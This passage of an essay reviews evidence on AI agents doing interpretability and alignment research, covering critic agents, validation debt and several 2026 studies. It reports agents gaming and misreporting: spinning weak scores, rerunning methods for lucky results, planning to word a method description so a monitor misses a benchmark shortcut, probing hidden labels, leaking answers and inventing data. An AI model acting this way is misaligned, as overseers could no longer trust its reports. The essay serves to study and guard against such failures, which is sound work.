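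Agents also put a positive spin on weak results. Goodfire gives the examples of an agent that calls an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" and one that builds its write-up around the single input in 100 that gave a positive result. Whether an F1 of 0.5 is meaningful depends on how many of the examples are positive. If half are, a classifier that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, which is better than the agent's result. If only 1% are, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 0.02, and 0.5 is a large improvement. The agent should report the score of this trivial classifier next to its own.

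The third failure is mistaking a bug for a real result. Goodfire has seen agents get 100% accuracy because of a mistake and accept the score at face value. A perfect score often means that the answer has leaked into the input. Suppose an agent trains a classifier on a model's activations to detect true statements, but only the true statements in its dataset end with a full stop. The classifier can then score 100% by detecting the full stop. A second classifier trained on only the last character of each statement would expose the leak, because it would also score 100%.

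Goodfire expected many of these habits to disappear as models improved. Chen and colleagues' more recent results suggest that the habits are at least easy to count now. Their monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

If a score has a standard error of 2 points, this kind of luck will make the best of 20 runs exceed the true value by about 3.7 points on average. In the study, though, only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true rate of cheating could also be higher than 2.4%, because that figure includes only what the monitor caught and because Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cases.

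### Critic agents

Goodfire uses a second model as a critic in several ways. A critic can review a finished experiment and list its errors, or it can watch the run and interrupt when the agent starts to cut corners. The researcher can also discuss the session with a critic while the agent works. In one such discussion, GPT-5 read the transcript of a session with Claude Sonnet 4 and found an error in the experiment's code.

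These examples show that critics sometimes catch real mistakes, but not how many they missed or how often they raised false alarms. We therefore can't tell whether Goodfire's critics save more time than they take. MechEvalAgent's agreement with human reviewers is better evidence, but it was measured on finished studies, not live sessions. Tan also warns that critics fail in their own ways and that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate them. Testing critics on the planted faults described in the previous section would be a reasonable start.

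Chen and colleagues require approval by a critic. Before training anything, each agent writes a short paper describing its method, with no results. The system then freezes the text so the agent can't reinterpret the method once it knows the score. One monitor reads the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checks that the code does what the paper describes. Neither relies on the description alone, which is useful because one agent planned to word its description so that training data modelled on a benchmark would look generic. The scoring program won't run code that has changed since its approval. A small team could get most of this protection from ordinary version control.

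It also seems wise to run the critic on a different company's model, as Goodfire did with GPT-5 and Claude, because two copies of one model may overlook the same things. Goodfire hasn't measured how much this helps.

### Validation debt

The results that agents have produced and no person has checked make up a project's validation debt. Suppose that an agent completes 12 experiments a day and that a person needs 2.2 hours to review each one, the average in Bai and colleagues' study. In an 8-hour day, the person can review 8 / 2.2 ≈ 3.6 experiments, which leaves about 8 unchecked. After t working days, the backlog is

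B = t × (12 − 8 / 2.2) ≈ 8.4t

At this rate, 42 experiments would be unchecked after one working week and 167 after four. Keeping up would take 26.4 hours of reviewing a day, which is more than three full-time reviewers could do. Even if each review took only an hour, one person would leave four experiments unchecked every day.

Commercial agents are approaching the point where this matters. Goodfire now sells Silico, an agent it built for its own researchers. According to the notes for *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a $1,000 monthly subscription covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and Goodfire hopes to double that within a couple of months. At the rate above, reviewing ten experiments would take 22 hours, and reviewing 20 would take 44. Goodfire says users can trace a result back to the work behind it, which might shorten the reviews,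 but its description includes no measurements.

Goodfire thinks that unreviewed experiments do less harm than unreviewed software. When agents write programs faster than people can read them, people gradually lose the ability to change the code themselves and have to keep using agents. Goodfire calls this deep validation debt. It thinks experiments create only shallow debt, because an unreviewed result doesn't prevent anyone from working on a related question.

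An error in a result that nobody uses wastes only computing time. But Goodfire also reports that researchers often start several follow-up experiments in parallel immediately after a successful one. If nobody has checked the first result, all the follow-ups may rest on the same mistake.

Errors then accumulate. If a conclusion needs five results and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%, assuming the errors are independent. Often they are not, because a mistake in one shared patching function can corrupt every experiment that calls it, and the wrong results will then be consistent with one another. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent invents a flawed metric, every later study that optimises for it inherits the flaw.

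Researchers also prefer to follow up exciting results, and bugs produce many of those. Suppose that out of 100 experiments, 4 lead to a real discovery and 6 have a bug that produces a false one. Then 60% of the apparent discoveries come from bugs.

The damage from a false null result can be harder to notice. An agent whose patch never took effect may record that a head has no role, and later agents that read the log will not study that head. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that logs of past experiments help models choose new ones, which is also a reason to mark the entries a person has checked.

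Running more agents is only a partial solution. Goodfire recommends having several agents work on the same open question and treats their agreement as replication. If each agent had an independent 20% chance of reaching a particular wrong answer, three agents would all reach it 0.8% of the time. If they all run on one model and misread the evidence in the same way, the figure could be as high as 20%.

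Experimental debt therefore stays shallow only until someone uses the result. A sensible policy is to check each result before anyone follows it up, cites it or adds it to the project's instructions. In the example above, one full-time reviewer can keep up if later work uses no more than about 30% of the experiments.

### When nobody can judge the result

All of this assumes that a careful reviewer can recognise an error. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research is most dangerous where this assumption fails. Their subject is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does much of the research needed to show that the next generation is safe, and they assume that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work. Their argument runs as follows:

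1. Some research tasks are crisp, such as writing the code for an experiment, because experts can agree on whether the work is right. Others are fuzzy, such as deciding what a result implies. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong.
2. Developers train agents partly on human approval. On those tasks, the training rewards work that looks right, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.
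3. Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes, use arguments that people can't follow and produce more work than anyone can read carefully.
4. Agents with the same weights and training data share errors, so ten papers that agree may be much weaker evidence than they seem.
5. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes. But if the mistake is a false conclusion that an advanced system is safe, the developer may deploy the system before anyone discovers it.

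Their example of an unfamiliar mistake is an agent naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

The second step seems the strongest, because it follows from how developers train these models. But Bowkis and colleagues present no experiment comparing undetected errors in agents' research with those in human research. They also acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

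Interpretability includes crisp questions, such as whether ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, and fuzzier ones, such as whether an explanation of the head is complete or whether a feature that detects deception in one model will still detect it in a more capable one. A safety argument would depend mostly on the fuzzy questions.

Chen and colleagues reply that some alignment work is comparatively safe to automate. They chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so they could judge methods by score rather than by a reviewer's opinion. They also tested the methods on benchmarks the agents never saw. In the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

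The reply is persuasive as far as it goes, but a score doesn't remove the need for judgement. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. Yet all ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They all passed because the test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, as Chen and colleagues report in an appendix. Someone still had to decide how large a drop was acceptable and whether the test could detect it.

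An agent can also raise a score in ways that nobody intended. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The agents found tricks that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the hidden labels by changing the answer to one test question, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

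One of the best ideas from that project also improved performance by only half a point in Anthropic's production training, which is within noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they adapted the idea was at fault. Either way, they could not tell from the original score whether the idea would work elsewhere.

Measurable tasks seem safer to delegate to a research agent, mainly because a fresh test can reveal errors that a reader would miss, though only errors that affect what the test measures.

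### Keeping the ability to check

Over-reliance comes partly from inattention. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 systematic review of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They expect reviewers who must rush through a lot of work to miss more mistakes.

A team can test whether seeing the agent's conclusions makes its reviewers miss faults. It could plant faults in a set of experiments, then give half of the reviewers the results with the agent's conclusions and the other half the results alone. If the first group finds fewer faults, reviewers should form their own view before reading what the agent concluded.

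Reviewers also need skills that they may stop practising. Someone who has never written a patching experiment is less likely to suspect that the positions are off by one. This makes it hard to decide how to use assistants in training, because a beginner can now get working code without learning how it works.

In September 2025, Neel Nanda advised newcomers to interpretability to use language models heavily, but not as a substitute for practice. He thinks the models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, so beginners who avoid them lose a good tutor. For coding exercises, however, he tells learners to use models only through a chat window and not to copy code from it, because he wants them to be able to code the core techniques, such as activation patching, themselves.

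For reading, he suggests summarising a paper in one's own words and asking a model what the summary gets wrong. Models tend to flatter the person asking, so he recommends presenting the summary as somebody else's and asking for blunt criticism. He also puts the same question to several models and treats a point that appears in two answers as unlikely to be invented. This check is reasonable for textbook material but less reliable for research findings, because models trained on similar text can repeat the same mistake.

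Once people are doing real projects, Nanda expects them to rely on coding assistants. He still wants them to read the code and to consider discarding a first draft that is full of bugs. If an assistant wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing. This takes a lot of time, but only the few experiments that support the main claim need it, and it keeps the researcher in practice.

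Experienced researchers have to learn different skills. Goodfire found that people who work with agents spend more of their time planning, writing down decisions and reviewing output. In the same Cognitive Revolution episode, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, recommends that researchers work on debugging and on knowing when to push back on an agent.

### A sample brief

A written brief can prevent some of the failures above, because it fixes the standard of success before the agent has any results to defend. This one concerns the backup name movers in GPT-2 small:

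| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | When heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are missing, why does the logit difference on IOI prompts fall so little? |
| Predictions | (a) If the final normalisation magnifies what other heads write, holding its factor at the unablated value will remove at least 80% of the compensation. (b) If backup heads change what they write, it will remove at most 20%. |
| Refuting result | Less than 20% refutes (a) as the main cause. More than 80% refutes (b). Anything in between means that neither is enough alone. |
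| Controls | Fixing the factor without ablating any heads must change nothing. Repeat the experiment on 99 random sets of two heads from layer 9 and one from layer 10, leaving out the name movers. |
| Data | Use 1,000 IOI prompts from at least five templates. Develop the code on 500, then run the final version once on the rest. List every exclusion. |
| Budget | Two hours on one graphics processor. If a control still fails after three attempts to repair it, stop and report the failure. |
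| Null result | "No clear answer" is an acceptable finding. Do not invent data, switch models or move the thresholds. |

The brief also has to define compensation, or the agent could choose whichever definition gives the neatest answer. One option is

compensation = D − F

where D is what the three heads add directly to the logit difference, relative to their average outputs, and F is how far the logit difference falls when the agent replaces them with those averages. Suppose that D is 2.0, and that F is 0.2 normally and 0.5 with the factor fixed. (These numbers are invented.) Compensation drops from 1.8 to 1.5, or by 17%, so magnification is not the main cause.

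The brief gives both predictions without revealing which one the researcher favours, because an optimistic agent may try to confirm the favourite. It also specifies the evidence required but not the order of the work. Wen and colleagues found during development that agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than with none, partly because the sequence rushed them into full experiments before they had tried a quick test. Wen and colleagues did not confirm this at full scale, but HYVE's fixed stages made it run interventions that Claude Code often skipped. Requiring certain experiments while letting the agent choose the order is a compromise between the two findings.

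A team could easily test whether permission to report a null result makes agents more honest. They could give an agent a brief that depends on a dataset it cannot download, run it 20 times with that permission in the brief and 20 times without, and compare how often the agent makes up the data.

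## Evidence on whether language models speed up discovery

An assistant that writes code in minutes doesn't necessarily speed up discovery, because supervising it and checking its work take time. Whether it does depends on the measure. An assistant could increase the amount of code a team writes, the number of experiments it runs, the number of papers it finishes, or the number of findings that later hold up. The first three are easy to count, but most people mean the fourth by faster discovery, and measuring that is slow because someone has to try to replicate the findings.

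An assistant can shorten a study without saving the researcher any time. If an agent works overnight, a study may finish in two days instead of five but take as many of the researcher's hours, because the researcher spends them reviewing the agent's work.

The studies below measure how much agents produce, how reviewers rate that output, or whether agents beat people on a numerical score. None compares similar interpretability projects done with and without an assistant, which would be the most direct test of whether language models speed up discovery.

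### Mechanist's four case studies

Wang, Fang and colleagues make the boldest claims about interpretability itself. They report that Mechanist made new discoveries in four case studies. Its agents, which were powered by Claude Opus 4.7, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, verified the results and decided what to revise.

The first case concerns subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from training data that seem unrelated to them. Earlier researchers had shown that if a "teacher" model prefers owls and writes sequences of numbers, a "student" model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. In the standard experiment, both start from the same base model. Mechanist instead tried training data that showed the opposite of the teacher's trait. It trained a teacher to give unsafe laboratory advice, had GPT-4o discard every unsafe answer, and trained a student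 on the safe ones. The student then chose unsafe answers to 48.6% of 133 questions with images, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

This would be an important safety finding, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, one answer that passed the filter recommends storing used sharps in containers until a healthcare provider confirms the collection instructions, without mentioning that the containers should be puncture-resistant. If many of the "safe" answers were this vague, the student may simply have learned from mediocre advice. Second, the main text describes the teacher and student as both starting from Qwen3.5-9B, but the appendix lists the teacher as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the appendix is right, the two models had different starting points, which makes the content of the answers a more likely explanation.

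A companion experiment used one base model throughout. A student was trained on pictures from a teacher that preferred bananas, with the banana pictures removed. When asked for its favourite fruit, the student drew bananas 25.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for the controls. However, the filter checked only the main fruit in each picture, so some pictures could still have had bananas in the background.

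In the second case, Mechanist studied how models handle prompts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles". The model must then say either where the final is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. Earlier work had shown that models confuse the two questions. Mechanist newly claimed that separate attention heads handle them. In the small model Pythia-1B, setting head 4.1 to zero cut accuracy on beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34. Setting three other heads to zero cut accuracy on facts from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on beliefs to 1.00. Removing random heads changed little.

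These effects are large, but they may have little to do with belief. "Los Angeles" appears in the prompt and "New Jersey" doesn't, so head 4.1 might just copy the place in the prompt while the other three heads counteract the copying. Comparing these heads with random ones can't rule this out. A better control would mention Los Angeles without saying that anyone believes anything about it. Copying alone doesn't fully fit the results either, since it predicts that removing head 4.1 should improve factual answers, but their accuracy afterwards was 0.71, no better than before. The pattern is also less clear in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, Mechanist had to remove 25 heads to get the effect on factual answers.

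The third case uses the belief heads to improve accuracy. A small classifier identifies the type of question from the model's activations and strengthens the matching heads. On new questions, this raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points for Pythia-410M, 8.8 for Pythia-1B and 3.5 for Pythia-2.8B. Adding a hint to the prompt raised it by at most 3.1 points, but hints were unlikely to help much because Pythia models aren't trained to follow instructions. The intervention seems to work, but it is weak evidence for the theory behind it because the biggest gain was in Pythia-410M, where Mechanist found no clean set of belief heads.

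In the fourth case, Mechanist searched the labels of an existing SAE for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, to find a feature linked to alpha helices, a common coiled shape in proteins. It then strengthened that feature while Evo 2 generated new sequences. Across 900 sequences, the predicted share of helix rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while strengthening a random feature gave 43.2%. Wang and colleagues present this as an alternative to generating many sequences and keeping the best, but they don't compare the two methods. The helix figures are also software predictions, not laboratory measurements.

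Mechanist's own verification agent checked its findings, and GPT-5.4 reviewed them separately. Three human experts also scored Mechanist, but on a different task, in which it tested the claims of 16 recent interpretability papers without seeing the papers. They gave it between 83% and 92% on four measures of reliability, roughly 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code. These scores are decent evidence that Mechanist can run a sound experiment when someone tells it what to test.

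It is not evidence that the four new findings are true. Goodfire's agent picked out a known genomics feature, so its result could be compared with an earlier human description. Mechanist's findings are new, so an outside team still needs to replicate them, and could start by testing the alternative explanations above. Wang and colleagues don't say how long people would have taken to do the same work. They thank a colleague for investigating DNA generation with Evo 2, so it is unclear how much of the fourth case the system did alone.

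### Nine hundred and thirty-six agents

Mechanist is one system with four findings. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment. It ran for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories, with 936 agents that shared a preprint server and published 936 studies. Times Higher Education lists mechanistic interpretability among the topics, along with the post-training of language models and research on agents.

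In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that people chose the broad topics, hardware and budgets but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of their experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could rerun them. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and that nobody has fully verified this.

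The agents produced 78 papers a week, but the experiment had no comparison group of people working on the same questions for the same length of time. It therefore measures output and quality, but not whether the agents sped up discovery.

To assess quality, Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated each paper out of 10 without being told who had written it:

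| Quality | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claims matched to evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail for reproducing the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Overall, the agents appeared much more rigorous than people and only slightly less original, but their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication procedure. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. This suggests that a good procedure matters more than whether agents are used.

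The Gemini raters saw only the text, and another part of the project casts doubt on such ratings. Ahmad and colleagues tried 21 set-ups in which a language model judged papers this way, and all 21 failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. Such a model's ratings for rigour may mostly reflect careful-sounding prose.

A second comparison found a much larger gap in originality. According to Maier, it compared 125 agent studies of continual learning (teaching a model new things without erasing old ones) with 166 papers on the subject that major conferences had accepted. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Times Higher Education gives the human figure as 89% and doesn't mention that the comparison covers only one topic. The comparison was demanding because conferences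 select for novelty. Still, 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with only 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there.

Neither account gives separate results for interpretability. Research in that field often aims to diagnose a problem, so the share of papers with a new fix might be a less suitable measure of its progress.

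**Flaws that only the code revealed.** In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, whose reviewers completed 1,408 reviews for $52.65. When a shortage of credit stopped the review panel, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, one prompt contained the functions the model was meant to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the warning, checked its own submission and found leaked answers too. Removing the leak cut the submission's accuracy from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

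Reviewers that read only the text did little better than if they had objected to every draft. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had openly described the limitation.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. These rates can't be applied to all 936 studies, because the editor tested papers that someone had already criticised. Still, the results show that a count of papers can greatly overstate the number of sound findings.

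The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. One agent plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and described them as a collapse in a model's ability to improve itself. However, only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, so the agents did publish failures. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

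### Research questions with no score

The agents in that experiment could choose convenient questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that human researchers had chosen and answered in work not yet published, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

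One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector for inputs that differ from the training data of a tabular-data model. Both are close to interpretability because the agents compared ways of steering a model and looked for signals in its internals. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional money for graphics processors.

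It handled the engineering without help, except for one bug in the surrounding software that people had to fix. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Eleven answered the question about whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, and nine of them expected that to happen.

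The papers were poor, however. The original authors gave them a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and much like their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the results were weak, and ended up with a narrow negative claim. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had over 100 hours left. It concluded that no useful signal existed because the few signals it had tried had failed.

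The projects failed despite feedback. Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision, yet neither agent started over. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

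Some of these findings may be specific to the set-up. There were only five runs. Two were pilots, and one repeated a question with GPT-5.6 Sol and showed most of the same faults. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which could have pushed them towards negative claims. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, the graders' criticisms are specific, and for one of the two projects readers can compare them with the agent's paper and logs.

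The shadow evaluations tested full delegation, which is harder than assistance. A researcher who checked the personas project after five hours could have told the agent to keep exploring, and the agent could then have run the experiments. Together they might have finished sooner than the researcher alone, but the evaluations did not test this arrangement.

### A research task with a score

Chen and colleagues got a much better result from the same model. Their agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each fault and shared their results.

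A method's score on a single benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities scored zero. For all ten faults, the model trained with the leading method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

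To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers to propose methods. Each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours and supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the quoted rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost $128 in model calls, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the graphics processors.

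But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents could. The scoring rule made this a severe handicap. Suppose an idea closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third. The geometric mean is then

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

When a method failed a benchmark, an agent would see which one and try to repair the method, while a researcher with the same idea got a zero and no second attempt. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took longer to outscore the best human idea, averaging 8.6 hours.

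The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck will have raised it somewhat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Wen and colleagues earlier reported that agents outperformed human researchers on another scored task, training a strong model with a weaker model's supervision.

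A lack of better ideas does not seem to have limited the agents' results. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents mostly adapted known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals belonged to one family of published methods. This work is useful, but it is closer to fast, thorough engineering than to discovering something unexpected.

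In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet had tuned its data against that audit, so the gap might be wider on a new test.

### What a measurable target changes

The agents that failed the shadow evaluations and the agents that reduced deception both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain the difference in results. The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents received a score on each benchmark after every attempt, so they could keep what helped and discard what didn't. Because they could try about 150 ideas, they didn't need good judgement about which ones were promising.

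The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, choose the data, judge whether an experiment was strong enough to refute an idea, and recognise when the whole approach had failed. Their only regular feedback was a review that was always negative, so they couldn't use it to tell whether they were getting closer.

The two projects differ in other ways, though. One used five cooperating agents, and the other used a single lead agent with helpers. Their standards for success also differed, because a training method can beat an untrained model without being worth a conference paper. A cleaner test would give the same agent one question in two forms, with and without a benchmark. The detector for unfamiliar data would be a good choice, because researchers could build a benchmark that measures how often it is right. If the agent made good progress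 with the benchmark and little without it, the score would be the main cause of the difference.

Some interpretability tasks can be scored, such as finding a feature that separates Portuguese from Spanish or a small circuit that preserves a model's output, but there is no score for whether the circuit explains the behaviour. Scores can also be misleading, as faithfulness sometimes was in the earlier comparison of equally large circuits. Agents will probably speed up searches for features and circuits well before they speed up explanations.

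### How much faster the whole project gets

Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to post-train a smaller model and saving its researchers several weeks, although this isn't in the models' system card. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. Neither company based its claim on a comparison of similar projects with and without the assistant.

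People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work aren't a safe substitute for measurement. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about their effect. The trial is more useful as evidence that people can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up.

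Even a real gain on one task can shrink when it becomes part of a larger project. If a stage takes a share f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

speed-up = 1 / Σ (f / s)

where the sum runs over all the stages. Consider an invented interpretability project that originally takes 100 hours. The assistant makes reading twice as fast and experiments four times as fast, but the extra output makes checking take half as long again:

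| Stage | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 15 | 7.5 |
| Ideas | 10 | 10 |
| Experiments | 45 | 11.25 |
| Checking | 20 | 30 |
| Writing | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 68.75 |

The project becomes about 1.45 times as fast (100 / 68.75), although its largest stage becomes four times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time, the total would be 57.5 hours and the speed-up only 1.74. If checking had stayed at 20 hours, the speed-up would be 1.70. If checking had grown to 61.25 hours, about three times the original, the assistant would save no time.

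The work of checking could plausibly grow that much when agents work unsupervised. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev, 2026) describes agents that took a few weeks to produce research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. A full review would take the people involved months. Some of those results have proofs that a computer can verify, but most claims in interpretability have no equivalent.

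The calculation also assumes that findings are as likely to hold up as before. Suppose 80% of a team's findings used to hold up and only 60% do with the assistant. The team then produces findings 1.45 times as fast, but sound findings only 1.45 × 0.60 / 0.80 ≈ 1.09 times as fast. If the share fell below about 55%, the team would produce sound findings more slowly than it did without the assistant.

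### A trial that would answer the question

A randomised trial could measure the speed-up directly. It might work like this:

1. Collect 41 interpretability questions from teams that have answered them and will keep the answers private until the trial ends.
2. Recruit 41 researchers and give each of them two questions, one to answer with an assistant and one without. Choose the order at random. Give every question to two people, one in each condition, so that hard questions don't all fall on one side.
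3. Record working hours automatically, including time spent reviewing the assistant's output, and stop each project after four weeks.
4. Put all the reports into one template and send them, with the code, to reviewers who don't know which condition they came from.
5. Six months later, have a separate team test every accepted finding on new prompts and, where the claim is general, on a second model.

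The main result would be the number of findings per 100 researcher-hours that survive step 5. The trial should also record lines of code, experiments and finished reports, to test whether these measures, which are easier to collect, predict the main one.

The figure of 41 comes from a standard formula for comparing two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of r, each condition needs about

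n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln r)²

projects, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of project time. With r = 1.45 and an assumed σ of 0.6, which means that project times typically vary by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, n is 41. Having each researcher work in both conditions should improve on this, because it cancels out differences in how fast people work.

That would be enough to compare times, but probably not to compare how reliable the findings are. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of findings that hold up would take about 80 accepted findings in each condition, and some projects will produce none. Several research groups would probably have to run the trial together.

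Reviewers should judge finished work, since experts' ratings of model-written ideas fell sharply after people carried out the ideas. The common template is meant to hide the condition from reviewers, because people often recognise AI-generated text, as reviewers did with the model-written proposals described earlier. Asking reviewers to guess the condition at the end would show whether the template had worked.

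The hardest part of such a trial may be getting researchers to work without an assistant. METR reported in 2026 that when it tried to repeat its trial, some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A trial without those tasks would miss the cases where assistants help most. Fixing the questions in advance avoids that problem, but researchers may still refuse to take part or give up halfway. If too many refuse, the organisers could compare an agent with a simple chat assistant instead. That would answer a narrower question, though perhaps a more practical one for a laboratory that already uses assistants every day.

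Assistants will also improve during the trial. The organisers could allow upgrades, record which model each researcher used, and keep assigning conditions at random throughout, so that they can compare projects from the same month.
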